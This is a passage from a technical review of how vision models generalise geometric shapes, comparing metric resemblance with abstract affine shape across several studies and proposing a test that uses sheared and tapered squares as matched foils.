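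*Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* (Wang and Varma, 2026) provides some evidence that training is responsible for the successes. Wang and Varma trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data and tested it on the 43 items after each pass. They compared its progress with the scores of 400 people aged 6 to 51, treating two passes as one year of life. The network improved overall, and its curve correlated with the human one at 0.50. A fixed measure such as pixel overlap would have scored the same after every pass, so the learned features must have contributed.

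Wang and Varma report that the network improved on four classes of concept: Euclidean geometry, geometrical figures, metric properties and topology. It hardly improved on chiral figures, symmetrical figures and transformations. Its progress correlated significantly with people's only for Euclidean geometry and geometrical figures; for topology the correlation was −0.05. They also acknowledge that, with one item per concept, the five matching pictures might share some other visual property that the sixth lacks, and that the network might be using this property to choose.

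The odd-one-out task is a little closer to a test of generalisation than the geon test, because the model has to group five varied pictures. But it doesn't teach the model a category and then test how far the model extends it.

### Regular and irregular quadrilaterals

Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) used a narrower version of the task, with 11 quadrilaterals ranging from a square to a figure with no parallel sides, equal sides or right angles. In each trial, five pictures showed the same quadrilateral at different sizes and orientations, and the sixth showed it with one corner moved. People made errors in fewer than 5% of trials with squares or rectangles and more than 40% with irregular figures. Baboons could do the task, but regularity didn't help them or simple neural networks. The researchers took this geometric regularity effect as a sign that people represent shapes by discrete properties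 such as parallelism, right angles and symmetry.

In *Human-Like Geometric Abstraction in Large Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) ran the original trials, about 60,000 in all, on DINOv2, CLIP and ResNet-50. They took each model's choice to be the picture that produced internal activity farthest from that produced by the others. DINOv2 and CLIP made more errors as the figures became less regular, and their errors across the 11 shapes followed the human pattern most closely. ResNet-50 showed no significant trend, and its errors were closer to the baboons'.

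This test has no separate metric baseline, but the altered corner moves by the same amount whatever the starting shape. A model that aligned the figures and compared corner positions should therefore be no better at detecting the altered square than the altered irregular figure. ResNet-50's flat profile fits this kind of metric resemblance, but the profiles of DINOv2 and CLIP do not.

Even so, a regularity effect is not the same as sensitivity to affine shape. The quantity q = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄ is zero for every parallelogram, and moving one corner by a step δ changes it by δ or −δ, whichever parallelogram it started from. A model that registered only q would therefore spot the moved corner equally well among squares, rectangles, rhombuses and slanted parallelograms. It would do worse on other quadrilaterals, whose q isn't zero and turns as the figure rotates. Difficulty would therefore rise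 in a single step between parallelograms and other quadrilaterals. People instead do best on squares and rectangles, so right angles, which are metric, contribute to the human effect. Campbell and colleagues report a trend across all 11 shapes for DINOv2 and CLIP, which can't separate the contribution of parallel sides from that of right angles.

In later comparisons of the same 11 quadrilaterals, DINOv2's last layer matched people's judgments of which ones look alike better than a CNN did, but it seems to reflect both discrete geometric properties and the visual resemblance that CNNs capture. DINOv2 was also trained to respond similarly to affine-transformed copies of an image, which may have contributed to its performance.

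The five matching pictures in each trial differ only by similarity transformations, so the quadrilateral task tests whether a model can detect an altered shape among rotated and resized copies of the original. It does not test whether a model puts a square and a slanted parallelogram in the same category.

Campbell and colleagues tested generalisation with Geoclidean, a task that Hsu, Wu and Goodman published in 2022. A participant sees a few examples of an invented category, such as a "wug", and decides whether a new figure belongs to it. The examples vary in their measurements but all follow the same Euclidean construction rules, which specify how lines and circles meet. Non-members have the same kinds of parts in different relations, so counting parts doesn't help.

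People were right 91% of the time, compared with 70% for CLIP, 66% for DINOv2 and 64% for ResNet-50. All three models did worse when the non-members followed rules close to those of the category. The large models' advantage over ResNet-50, which was clear for the quadrilaterals, shrank to a few percentage points when the task required extending a category from examples. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a fixed list of activity values for each image may not capture the relations between parts well enough. Here too, a metric baseline would have been useful, because 64% is hard to interpret without knowing what a comparison of outlines would score on the same figures.

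### Objects made of points

Fu, Kellman and Lu (2025), in *Hierarchical Abstraction Enables Human-Like 3D Object Recognition in Deep Learning Models*, avoided the problem of texture by using models that classify point clouds instead of photographs. Each point cloud is a set of 1,024 points on the surface of a three-dimensional object, which the model assigns to a category such as chair or piano. Kellman and Lu had also worked on the study of circles and squares made of small parts. This time the team compared DGCNN, a convolutional model that builds features from neighbouring points, with Point Transformer, which uses attention and reduces the number of points in stages. Both had learned 40 categories from 9,843 objects.

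In the first experiment, the team removed points at random. With only 20% of the points left, people chose the correct category from ten options for 86.4% of the objects. Point Transformer scored 87.1% and DGCNN 48.6%. Both models had been trained on objects with points randomly removed, though less severely than in this test. The team then removed parts of Point Transformer to see what made it robust. Removing attention reduced its accuracy only mildly, but removing the thinning step caused a large drop when points were sparse. Adding this step to DGCNN raised its accuracy with 20% of the points from 48.6% to 82.9%. The team concludes that building progressively coarser summaries of the object matters more than attention.

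The second experiment rebuilt each object out of small cubes. Fu and colleagues modelled this on the sawtooth silhouettes, which VGG-19 had failed to recognise, but the point-cloud models performed well on the cubes. DGCNN was still 95.7% correct with cubes of side 0.1, on a scale where the whole object fits inside a sphere of radius 1. At 0.2 its accuracy fell to 74.3%, still above the 66.8% that people scored on the same objects, though Fu and colleagues call the sharp drop brittle.

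Unlike most of the tests above, this one measures generalisation, because the models apply learned categories to altered objects. It is good evidence that a model trained on shape alone can use an object's overall form, but much weaker evidence that it learns abstract shape. Removing points leaves the remaining ones where they were, and rebuilding an object from small cubes moves its surface only slightly. A model that stored typical objects and compared the positions of points would probably do well in both experiments. Stretching or shearing the objects would have been a harder test for such a model.

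### What a readout can use

Most of the tests in this section rely on distances between patterns of activity, in which every feature counts according to its raw size. Defenders of the abstract view can reply that this underrates the models, because learning a new category requires a readout, a final stage that gives each feature its own weight. If some features register whether sides are parallel, a readout can rely on those and ignore the rest. The study by Campbell and colleagues gives an example of information that these distances miss. They trained a linear readout to predict a figure's complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that would draw it. The readout explained 59% of the variation using ResNet-50's activity, close to the 61% for CLIP and 65% for DINOv2, even though ResNet-50 had shown no regularity effect.

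The reply is correct as far as it goes, but it also makes a successful readout weaker evidence. Kubilius and colleagues point out that a readout from even a simple grid of edge filters could sort their nine invented shapes into spiky, smooth and cube-like, although the distances between the filters' responses don't group the shapes that way. A readout that succeeds after training on a distinction shows that the features carry it, but a readout trained on something else might not use it.

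Suppose a model's features record both m, the total distance that a square's corners have moved, and |q|, how far the resulting figure departs from a parallelogram. A readout trained on squares then scores new figures by the weighted distance d = am + b|q|, with weights a and b. For the sheared square, m = 1 and |q| = 0, so d = a. For the tapered square, m and |q| are both 0.2, so d = 0.2a + 0.2b. The readout places the sheared square, which is a parallelogram, closer to the training squares only if a is less than 0.2a + 0.2b, that is, if b is more than four times a.

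The training squares don't determine this ratio, because m and |q| are zero for all of them. Only the other categories in the training set could determine it, and if none of them contains slanted or tapered figures, they may barely constrain it.

The geon triplets are a much weaker test. The metric and non-accidental variants are about equally far from the base in pixels, so a modest extra weight on the non-accidental property is enough to make the non-accidental variant more distant. A network could therefore pass all 22 triplets with b only twice a, but a readout with those weights would still accept the tapered square before the slanted parallelogram.

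## The view that training decides which kind a model acquires

The squares in the training set don't determine the ratio of b to a, but the rest of the training might. On the third view, deep networks have no inherent tendency towards either metric resemblance or abstract shape, and training selects between them. Which one they acquire can depend on the images themselves, on augmentation (adding altered copies of the images under the same labels) or on the objective (the quantity that training is meant to improve).

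On this view, many of the results so far don't really conflict. Baker and colleagues' AlexNet distinguished circles from squares by their corners because corners were enough to do so, and most of its answers changed once the team made corners useless.

The view is only worth arguing about if it claims that the right training can give the same network either kind of generalisation, since it is not in dispute that training has some effect. Success is easy to misread, because a network may learn to accept slanted squares in two ways. Slant may no longer affect its answer, which would mean it has acquired an abstract category. Or it may now accept slants up to the largest in its training set, in which case it still generalises by metric resemblance, with a wider margin.

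### Stretches and shears in training recipes

Augmentation is the most direct way for training to influence how a model generalises, because researchers choose the transformations. A very common one is the random resized crop, which *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos, 2021) analyses step by step. For an image of width W and height H, the procedure draws an area fraction s between 0.08 and 1 and an aspect ratio r. It cuts a patch √(sHWr) wide and √(sHW/r) high from anywhere in the image and resizes it to a square, usually 224 by 224 pixels. Resizing scales the patch r times as much vertically as horizontally.

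PyTorch, the library whose version of the crop they followed, draws r from between 3/4 and 4/3 by default. An upright square can therefore become a rectangle with one side up to a third longer than the other, and a square standing on its corner can become a rhombus with angles of about 74 and 106 degrees. Some longer recipes also shear the image. PyTorch's versions of AutoAugment and RandAugment include shears of up to 0.3, which tilt an upright edge by about 17 degrees. The square in the opening example is outside this range, with a shear of 0.5 and a tilt of 27 degrees. It is also outside the crop's range, because a shear of 0.5 has the same effect as rotating the figure, stretching it by 1.64 to 1 and rotating it again.

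Shearing the training squares by up to 0.3 moves each top corner by up to 0.3, so m reaches 0.6 while |q| stays at zero. The readout has to accept all of these sheared copies, and two solutions fit them perfectly. If a is close to zero, the readout will accept a square sheared by any amount. If a and b are both 1 and the cut-off is d = 0.6, it will accept every training copy and the tapered square (d = 0.4) but reject the square sheared by 0.5 (d = 1).

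Adding the tapered square to the training set under another label would rule out the second solution, but it wouldn't guarantee that the model accepts the square sheared by 0.5 before the tapered one. The added example requires 0.2a + 0.2b to exceed 0.6a, so b must be more than twice a, but the model accepts the sheared square first only if b is more than four times a.

The stretching seems to do little even for ordinary accuracy. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet without augmentation labelled 63.5% of new photographs correctly, against 70.1% with the full crop. Shifting the images by up to 30% raised this to 69.1%. When the researchers added random crop sizes to the shifts, the network scored 69.3% with stretching and 69.2% without.

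They also measured how much transforming an image changes a network's internal activity, relative to the difference between two randomly chosen images. Training made both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer more invariant to shifts and to changes of colour and lighting, but less invariant to rotation and shear. The photographs influenced these changes in invariance more than the augmentation did. Training tended to reduce invariance to transformations that don't account for the differences between ImageNet photographs of the same category.

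This counts against the argument that models learn affine tolerance just from photographs of doors and mugs taken at a slant. But it isn't decisive, because shearing a whole photograph also tilts the ground and every tree in it, which a real change of viewpoint rarely does. Models might respond differently to a single sheared figure on a blank background.

Augmentation also does not guarantee tolerance, even within the range of transformations used in training. Bouchacourt and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which networks trained on rotated and shifted images were still not invariant to those rotations and shifts at test.

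### Linking successive views

A child turning a cup over sees many outlines in a few seconds, all belonging to one object. Some models learn from this continuity in time, without any labels. Rolls (2021), in *Learning Invariant Object and Spatial View Representations in the Brain*, reviews experiments with VisNet, his own four-layer model of the primate visual system. After each image, VisNet changes the weight of a connection by

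δw = αȳx,

where x is the input along the connection, α is a learning rate and ȳ is a running average, or trace, of the receiving neuron's output. The trace combines the neuron's present output y with its previous trace: ȳ(now) = (1 − η)y(now) + ηȳ(before). With η at its typical value of 0.8, a neuron that fires with strength 1 at one view and then falls silent has a trace of 0.2, then 0.16, then 0.128. Inputs active during those later views still gain strength, so the neuron starts responding to them as well. Views that follow one another closely end up producing the same response.

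One experiment used seven thin objects: three with concave sides of differing depth, one with straight parallel sides, and three with convex sides. Tilting an object towards or away from the viewer changes how curved its edges look, but never makes a concave edge straight. After training on sequences of these tilting objects, VisNet's neurons generalised over the degree of curvature but distinguished concave, straight and convex edges. A slightly concave edge is closer to a straight edge than to a deeply concave one on most measures, so a rule based on closeness alone would probably have put the boundaries elsewhere.

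A second experiment most clearly supports the view that training decides which kind a model acquires. It used pictures of four flags in winds of different strengths. When successive pictures showed one flag in several winds, VisNet learned to tell the flags apart whatever the wind. When they showed different flags deformed in the same way, it learned to tell the deformations apart whatever the flag. Rolls stresses that the network and the pictures were identical in both cases and only the order changed.

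The flags also show that straightness has little special status in this model. If the training film showed someone bending a hose, the same rule should link straight edges with curved ones. The curvature result does not establish whether the neurons had learned "concave" or a chain of linked curvatures. Showing VisNet a concavity much deeper than any in its training sequences would help distinguish the two.

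Parker and Serre (2015), in *Unsupervised invariance learning of transformation sequences in a model of object recognition*, added a similar mechanism to HMAX, whose 1999 version passed Kubilius and colleagues' geon test. They filmed about 240 clips of 12 kinds of household object, moving the camera slowly around each one. Each top-level unit in the standard model takes the strongest response among detectors for one feature at different positions and sizes. Parker and Serre's units also pooled over views of the feature that occurred within about 300 milliseconds of each other.

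They then made two changes to each of 36 simple shapes, a non-accidental one and a metric one at least as large in pixels, and compared the effects. Before the extension, the non-accidental change altered a unit's response by 20% on average and the metric change by 22%. After the extension, the averages were 35% and 24%. Accuracy at naming the filmed objects across viewpoints rose from 85.6% to 95.2%.

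Parker and Serre had reasoned that learning to ignore rotation would make the units less sensitive to metric changes relative to non-accidental ones. This happened, but only because the response to non-accidental changes grew; the response to metric changes did not shrink. The two averages come from somewhat different sets of units, so small differences between them mean little. The extended model became better at distinguishing straight from curved, but not more tolerant of different curvatures, and a category that includes shapes of different curvatures needs that tolerance.

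### Three-dimensional objects from many sides

In *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) trained much larger networks on multiple views. They used a triplet test in which one alternative shows the reference object from a new viewpoint and the other shows a different object of the same category, so guessing gives 50%. People were right 89% of the time. CNNs trained on ImageNet averaged 70%, vision transformers 71% and DINOv2 models 73%.

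The team then trained new networks on 30,565 computer models of objects in 13 categories, each rendered from 50 viewpoints. A ResNet-50 trained to respond similarly to different views of the same object scored 86% on new objects from those categories. A light field network, which has to render an object from a second viewpoint given an image from the first, scored up to 93%. Networks of the same designs, trained on the same objects without an objective that linked different views, all scored below 60%, so the objective had a large effect.

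But the benefit depended on familiar categories. When O'Connell and colleagues removed all cars, all planes or all chairs from the training set, every multi-view network did markedly worse on the missing category. They also tested the original networks on smooth, branching, computer-generated objects that were new to both networks and people. The best network scored 64% and people scored 65%, but the trials the networks got right matched those people got right no better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that much larger training sets might narrow these gaps.

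They connect their findings with work by Biscione and Bowers, who found that CNNs become invariant to a transformation only when the training images vary in that respect. This supports the view that training decides which kind of generalisation a model acquires, but it also suggests that training supplies tolerance to particular kinds of variation.

Even the successes are more about metric shape than abstract shape. Two chairs often have the same parts in the same arrangement, so a network has to use their proportions to tell them apart. The training objective rewards a network for ignoring changes in viewpoint while still distinguishing objects by their lengths and angles.

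### Teaching a relation directly

If ordinary training doesn't reward abstract relations, researchers can try to teach one explicitly. In *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), Baker, Garrigan, Phillips and Kellman retrained AlexNet and ResNet-50, both already trained on ImageNet, on three two-way tasks. The networks had to judge whether two outlines had the same shape, whether a dot lay inside a closed outline, and whether the polygon with a red dot had more sides than the other polygon. The team then changed the figures and kept the relation. These are the results with all weights free to change:

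| Task and test images | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Same or different: training shapes, new images | 82.2% | 56.0% |
| New blobs of the same kind | 58% | 45% |
| Rectangles | 50% | 50% |
| Inside or outside: new images like the training ones | 74.0% | 99.8% |
| Outlines with more bumps | 63% | 76.7% |
| Squares | 65% | 59.7% |
| Much larger outlines | 57% | 60.0% |
| More or fewer sides: polygons with 3 to 5 sides | 99.7% | 100% |
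| Polygons with 6, 8 or 10 sides | 50% | 50% |

People learned each task from 150 images with feedback, and their accuracy didn't drop significantly on the new figures. (Only six people did each of the first two tasks and twelve did the third. One of the twelve learned the training polygons well but hardly generalised, much like the networks.)

The polygon result bears most directly on the distinction between metric and abstract shape, because every affine map preserves the number of sides. The training polygons were regular, so a network could use their angles instead of the number of sides. Baker and colleagues point out that a dot in a polygon with 108-degree corners always meant "more", because pentagons had the most sides, and a dot in one with 60-degree corners always meant "fewer". Only squares required a further check. They call this explanation speculative, but it fits the errors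 well. Hexagons, octagons and decagons have corners of 120, 135 and 144 degrees, all wider than a pentagon's, so a network relying on wide corners should answer "more" every time, as the fully retrained AlexNet did.

In this case, a metric property and an abstract one were equally predictive during training, and the network relied on the metric one. Someone who thinks that training decides which kind a model acquires can reply that training on irregular polygons would have broken the link between angles and number of sides. The experiment did not include that condition.

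AlexNet called every pair of rectangles "same", although half the pairs had different proportions. This is the correct answer about affine shape, because all rectangles are affine-equivalent. But AlexNet scored poorly on new blobs, so it is unlikely to have been abstracting affine shape. The researchers suggest instead that rectangles have few local features by which to tell them apart.

In the conference poster *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025), from the same group, tested whether a network built for comparison would do better. They trained a twin network made of two AlexNets on pairs of objects that could match in colour, texture or shape, with two of these properties relevant in each condition. The network learned best when shape was irrelevant, the condition in which people learned worst. On new colours, textures and shapes,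 the network reached 62% accuracy in that condition and no more than 55% in the others, while people scored about 80%.

Results from Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, suggest that training can overcome this apparent limit. They took a vision transformer with CLIP training and trained it further on pairs of black squiggles. It then averaged 97.8% on three unfamiliar kinds of image: handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. On realistic scenes with two three-dimensional objects, rotated independently, CLIP transformers scored 80 to 90% with no further training. A transformer or ResNet-50 trained on squiggles from scratch did no better than guessing.

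Several differences besides the design could explain the contrast with AlexNet. In their 2023 experiment, Baker and his co-authors drew all the training pairs from 20 shapes, which a network could nearly memorise, whereas Tartaglini and colleagues used 1,200 training objects. CLIP had also learned from 400 million captioned images, far more than ImageNet contains.

The training pairs also determined which properties the transformer compared. After training on coloured, textured shapes, it judged two objects with the same colour and texture but different shapes to be "same" 89% of the time. After training on the same shapes in plain grey, it did so only 2% of the time. This is close to what the view predicts, since the same starting network switched to another cue when one was removed from the new training images.

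However, the transformer learned "same" as identity. The "same" pairs in training were identical pixel by pixel, so by that rule a square and its sheared copy are different. Transfer to the rotated objects shows that the transformer tolerated some change, but those objects also differed in colour and texture, so it didn't have to match them by shape. A network can apply "same" to almost any pair of objects and still compare them metrically.

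### Faces without texture

Removing every cue except geometry is a more radical way to select for shape. *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception in models* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on photographs of faces with networks trained on textureless faces, which differ from one another only in geometry. The networks trained on photographs barely generalised to the geometric task, while those trained on geometry readily generalised to faces with texture.

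The asymmetry makes sense, since photographs contain both kinds of cue and a network can succeed on them while making little use of geometry. *Comparison of human and marmoset basic-level face categorization based on shape* reports a similar weakness in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which had difficulty with purely geometric differences between faces and did better once the researchers added skin colour and moderate texture. However, Strehle and Tong, in *Face-trained deep neural network shows human-like shape bias in face similarity judgments*, report a human-like preference for shape in a network trained to recognise faces, which they tested by varying the shape and texture of computer-generated faces separately.

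Lee and colleagues also got networks to learn geometry from ordinary coloured faces, by training them to identify emotions as well as people. A smile changes the shape of a face but leaves most of its surface appearance the same, so texture is a poor guide to emotion. Networks trained this way on just four people generalised to strangers, and did better than standard models trained to classify hundreds of people. Their errors in identifying faces and emotions were also more human-like.

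This is good evidence that the training objective can lead a network to use geometry, but the geometry is mostly metric. Faces have the same parts in roughly the same arrangement, and people differ in the distances and curvatures between them. A network trained to tell people apart by geometry therefore has to preserve the differences that an affine category ignores.

### The same pieces in a different arrangement

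Doshi, Konkle, Fel and Alvarez made the broadest comparison of training methods in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, testing 86 trained models. A visual anagram is a pair of pictures made from the same 16 square patches, which might depict a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

The team made such pairs with a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, the model estimated how to make the picture more like the first animal and how to make a rearranged version more like the second. The program then put the second estimate back into the original order and combined it with the first. The two finished pictures contain the same patches, so only the arrangement can distinguish the wolf from the elephant. A vision model gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both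 pictures correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81.

Of two transformers of the same size and type, with nearly equal accuracy on ImageNet, the one trained on labelled photographs got 23.6% of the pairs right, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, got 77.8%. (The published percentages fit a test of 72 pairs, which would make these scores 17 and 56.) A DINOv2 transformer, trained without labels, scored 61.1%, and a standard ResNet-50 scored 16.7%.

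Models trained on photographs repainted in other textures, or on images altered to fool them, had a higher shape bias but did little or no better on the anagrams. A model can score high on shape bias just by relying less on texture, without getting any better at combining parts.

To check whether the best models used clues at the seams between patches, the team tested three BagNets, whose units respond only to small regions. All three scored 5.5% or less. The team also restricted attention in the DINOv2 transformer. Its score fell severely when patches in the middle layers could attend only to their near neighbours, but changed little when they could attend only to distant patches. The transformer trained on labelled photographs relied less on distant patches, although its design allows the same long-range connections.

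Training on captions or without labels can therefore produce models that use arrangement, which is strong evidence against the local claim as a general account of deep networks. It isn't evidence against the metric claim. Moving patches around changes the whole layout drastically, so a model that compared whole figures by the positions of their parts could also tell the wolf from the elephant. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because SigLIP and DINOv2 learned from different and much larger image collections than ImageNet's standard set.

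### What would refute the view

The view is empty if its defenders can credit training with any result after the fact. To be testable, it has to predict, from a description of a network's training, how the network will generalise, including to figures outside the training range.

Suppose researchers trained a network on many categories of figure, always giving sheared copies the original's label and equally displaced tapered copies a different one. If the network still classified sheared copies correctly only up to about the largest shear it had seen in training, even with more varied figures, better objectives and other designs, then training would only be widening a metric margin. That would count against the view. It would count equally against the view if networks kept generalising to large shears after being consistently rewarded for separating sheared squares from upright ones, because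 abstract shape would then not depend on training in the way the view claims.

The view would also be hard to defend if the same training regularly produced different kinds of generalisation, and Tartaglini and colleagues' results suggest that it might. After CLIP training and further training on squiggles, the transformer averaged 97.8% on unfamiliar kinds of image and the ResNet-50 83.9%. When the further training used handwritten characters instead, the ResNet did better, averaging 88.9% to the transformer's 82.0%. Chance also affected the results. The transformer's 97.8% is based on medians over five runs that differed only in their random seed, and one of those runs transferred substantially worse than the rest.

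## How affine-equivalent families could separate the two

A network trained on upright squares that also accepts a slanted one might be relying on abstract shape, or on metric resemblance with a wide margin. To tell which, a researcher needs figures that the two criteria would classify differently.

Affine-equivalent families can partly separate generalisation by abstract shape from generalisation by metric resemblance. A family consists of one figure and everything that affine transformations can turn it into, so the square's family is the parallelograms. The researcher trains a model on one member of each family, perhaps moved and resized but never stretched or sheared, and then tests it on the other members.

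High scores on those other members wouldn't be enough to show that a model generalises by abstract shape. If the categories are squares, triangles and pentagons, a moderately slanted square still resembles a square more than a triangle or pentagon, so a model that only compared outlines would label it correctly. Making the families more alike doesn't fix this. Suppose the two categories are a unit square and the same square with its top edge shortened to 0.9, and the test figure is the square sheared by 0.6. With all three centred at the same point, the squared distances between matching corners add up to 0.36 between the test figure and the square, and 0.365 between the test figure and the tapered one. A model that picked the nearest stored figure would therefore be right without detecting that the test figure's opposite sides are parallel.

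The test therefore also needs foils, which are comparison shapes that lack the abstract property but are metrically at least as close to the training shape as the affine variant is. Green uses this comparison for human vision, and the test applies it to a category that a model has learned.

### A square, a slant and a taper

In the smallest version of the test, the model learns the unit square as one of several categories, and then the researcher shows it the sheared square and the tapered one.

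| Change from the unit square | Sheared by 0.6 | Top edge cut to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest that any corner moves | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Largest change in an angle | 31° | 2.9° |
| Largest change in an edge length | 17% | 10% |
| Overlap with the square (intersection over union) | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Pairs of parallel sides | 2 | 1 |

With the square centred on the origin, the shear sends (x, y) to (x + 0.6y, y), so each corner moves sideways by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The upright sides lean by arctan 0.6, about 31 degrees, and lengthen from 1 to √1.36, about 1.17. At height y, the square and the parallelogram share a strip 1 − 0.6|y| wide, which averages 0.85 over the height of the figure. Each has an area of 1, so together they cover 1.15, and the fraction they share is 0.85/1.15, about 0.74. The taper moves two corners by 0.05 and makes the upright sides lean by 2.9 degrees. The tapered figure lies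 inside the square, so the fraction they share is its area, 0.95.

These numbers slightly overstate how much the parallelogram differs from the square, because rotating it by about 17 degrees would bring it closer. Todd and Petrov describe Procrustes methods, which find the best shift, rotation and rescaling before measuring the difference that remains. Measured this way, as an angle, the parallelogram is still 0.28 radians from the square, and the tapered figure is only 0.044 radians from it.

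As with the earlier pair, a network that generalises by metric resemblance should favour the tapered figure, one that uses an affine category should favour the sheared figure, and one that relies on coarse local features should favour neither. If training decides the choice, it can't be predicted from the figures alone, and copies of the same network should differ depending on their training. A copy trained on other figures to keep a label across slants and change it across tapers should favour the sheared square, and a copy trained on the reverse rule should favour the tapered one.

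This is a severe test, and passing it would be impressive. The discussion of readouts used the weighted distance d = am + b|q|, where m is the total distance the corners move and |q| is the departure from a parallelogram. The sheared square has m = 1.2 and |q| = 0, and the tapered square has 0.1 for both. The sheared square is closer only if 1.2a < 0.1a + 0.1b, which requires b to be more than 11 times a. A model could weight the loss of parallel sides ten times as heavily as displacement and still place the tapered square closer, so failing the test wouldn't show that the model is insensitive to parallelism.

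### Varying the size of the change

A graded test would show how much weight parallelism gets. The version below is reasoning from the definitions, not a published measure.

The test needs a scale for the size of an affine change that covers both stretches and shears. The matrix A turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse, and A's singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipse's two axes. The ratio of the larger to the smaller, s, is 1 for any similarity transformation and increases with distortion. A shear by k has singular values (√(k² + 4) ± k)/2. For k = 0.6 these are 1.34 and 0.74, so s is 1.81. For a square, s also determines the Procrustes difference, whose tangent is (s − 1)/(s + 1) regardless of the direction of the stretch.

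The foils' distortion needs to increase in step with the variants'. Shortening only the top edge, as in the taper above, is partly an affine change, because half of the top corners' movement amounts to squeezing the whole square to 95% of its width. Moving the top corners inwards and the bottom corners outwards by the same amount avoids this. When each corner moves by 0.30, the foil closely matches the square sheared by 0.6. Every corner moves equally far, every angle changes by 31 degrees and the overlap is again 0.74. The sides differ only in that they lean towards each other instead of the same way.

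The match fails on edge length, though, because the top and bottom edges become 0.4 and 1.6. That puts the figure farther from the square than the variant is, so strictly it isn't a foil. Moving each corner by 0.08 instead gives edges of 0.84 and 1.16 and a lean of 9 degrees. The resulting figure is closer to the square than the sheared square is on every measure in the table. A careful experimenter would run both series, one matched on displacement and one that meets the stricter definition.

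For each value of s, the experimenter then plots how often the model gives the training figure's label to the variants and, separately, to their matched foils. A foil has no s of its own, so it takes the s of the variant it is matched to. The rate for variants is the model's accuracy, and the rate for foils is its false-positive rate.

| Variants, as s grows | Matched foils | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
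| Flat | Falling | An affine category, at least over the range tested |
| Falling | Falling at the same rate | Metric resemblance, on the matched measures |
| Falling | Falling faster | Both count, with some weight on the abstract property |
| Falling | Flat, or falling more slowly | The model uses something the foil keeps and the variant loses |
| Flat | Flat | Coarse features, or a wider category such as "four-sided" |
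| Flat, then a sudden drop | Any | A metric margin, if the drop comes near the largest distortion in training |

Mirror symmetry is a likely explanation for the fourth row. A symmetrical taper keeps the square's left-right symmetry while a shear destroys it, so a model could favour the foil for that reason. Foils that combine a smaller shear with a taper would remove this advantage. The fifth row needs extra figures, such as one with a fifth corner or a bent side. If the model also labels those as squares, probably either its features are too coarse to register the change or it has so few labels that "square" is the closest one available.

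Most real models would probably fall in the third row, where b can be calculated relative to a. In the series matched on displacement, a variant and its foil have the same m, and the foil's |q| equals m, so the variant is at distance am and the foil at (a + b)m. Suppose the model's use of the label drops to half at a displacement of m₁ for variants and m₂ for foils. Then am₁ = (a + b)m₂, so b/a = m₁/m₂ − 1. If the halfway points are 1.2 and 0.3, b is three times a. Such a model gives parallel sides substantial weight but would still fail the three-shape test. The calculation assumes that the weighted distance is roughly the right description and that the label's use declines with d, whether exponentially or in some other way.

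Random seeds can change how well a network transfers, so the experimenter should plot these lines for each of several training runs, not only for their average. If half the runs had flat lines and half had steep ones, the average would show a moderate slope that no run had.

### Families that make poor tests

Some figures have no useful family. An affine map on the plane has six adjustable numbers, four in A and two in b. A triangle's three corners have six coordinates, so any triangle can be mapped onto any other. This means no triangle can be a foil for another triangle, and likewise no ellipse can be a foil for another ellipse. A four-sided figure has eight coordinates, two more than the map's six numbers can match, so two four-sided figures can differ in affine shape.

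In *Minimal Information to Determine Affine Shape Equivalence*, Wagemans, Van Gool and colleagues (2000) showed people two patterns of four points side by side and asked whether they were affine-equivalent. Performance (d′) ranged from 1.5 to 2.7, where 0 is guessing. In a yes-or-no task with no bias towards either answer, that would be about 77% to 91% correct. Performance depended on viewing time and on how much information participants had for matching the points, but it varied little with the complexity of the affine transformation. People can therefore judge affine equivalence when asked to, which makes a human comparison practical. The result doesn't show that they would extend a newly learned category to affine-equivalent shapes without instructions.

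Squares pose a separate problem because stretching one along a side produces a rectangle, which keeps all four right angles. A model that had learned "four right-angled corners" would accept every rectangle and reject every taper, so it would appear to have an affine category. The ResNet-50 that put a rectangle and a right triangle closer to "square" than to "circle" may have been doing something similar. Stretching along a diagonal creates the same problem with side lengths, because the resulting rhombus keeps four equal sides.

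The shear by 0.6 avoids both shortcuts, since its angles are about 59 and 121 degrees and its sides are 1 and 1.17. Experimenters can also include rectangles and rhombuses and plot them separately. If a model's line is flat for rectangles but falls for oblique shears with the same s, right angles probably explain the difference. Another option is to train the model on an irregular parallelogram, so that it has no right angles to learn.

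### Which distance to match

The definition of a foil depends on metric closeness, but no single measure of closeness is generally accepted. Todd and Petrov illustrate this with two altered squares. One has a corner moved sideways, and the other has a whole edge moved, which makes it a rectangle. By overlap and Procrustes distance, moving the corner is the smaller change. By a comparison of angles, it is the larger one, and the rectangle doesn't count as a change at all. Measures based on convexity and on topology detect neither change.

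Stretched squares have a second problem, because a rectangle is at zero distance from the square by the angle measure. No tapered figure can be as close, so a stretched square and a tapered one can't satisfy the definition on every measure. For the sheared and tapered squares above, all the measures in the table agree.

Morgenstern, Hartmann and colleagues (2021), in *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity*, took the opposite approach and combined 109 shape descriptors, ranging from area to descriptions of an outline as a sum of waves. They found that the descriptors differed widely in their sensitivity to rotation, bloating and other changes. Using more than 25,000 animal silhouettes, they reduced the descriptors to a 22-dimensional space called ShapeComp. They fitted nothing to human data, yet distances based on all 109 descriptors correlated at 0.63 with people's judgments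 of how alike animal silhouettes look.

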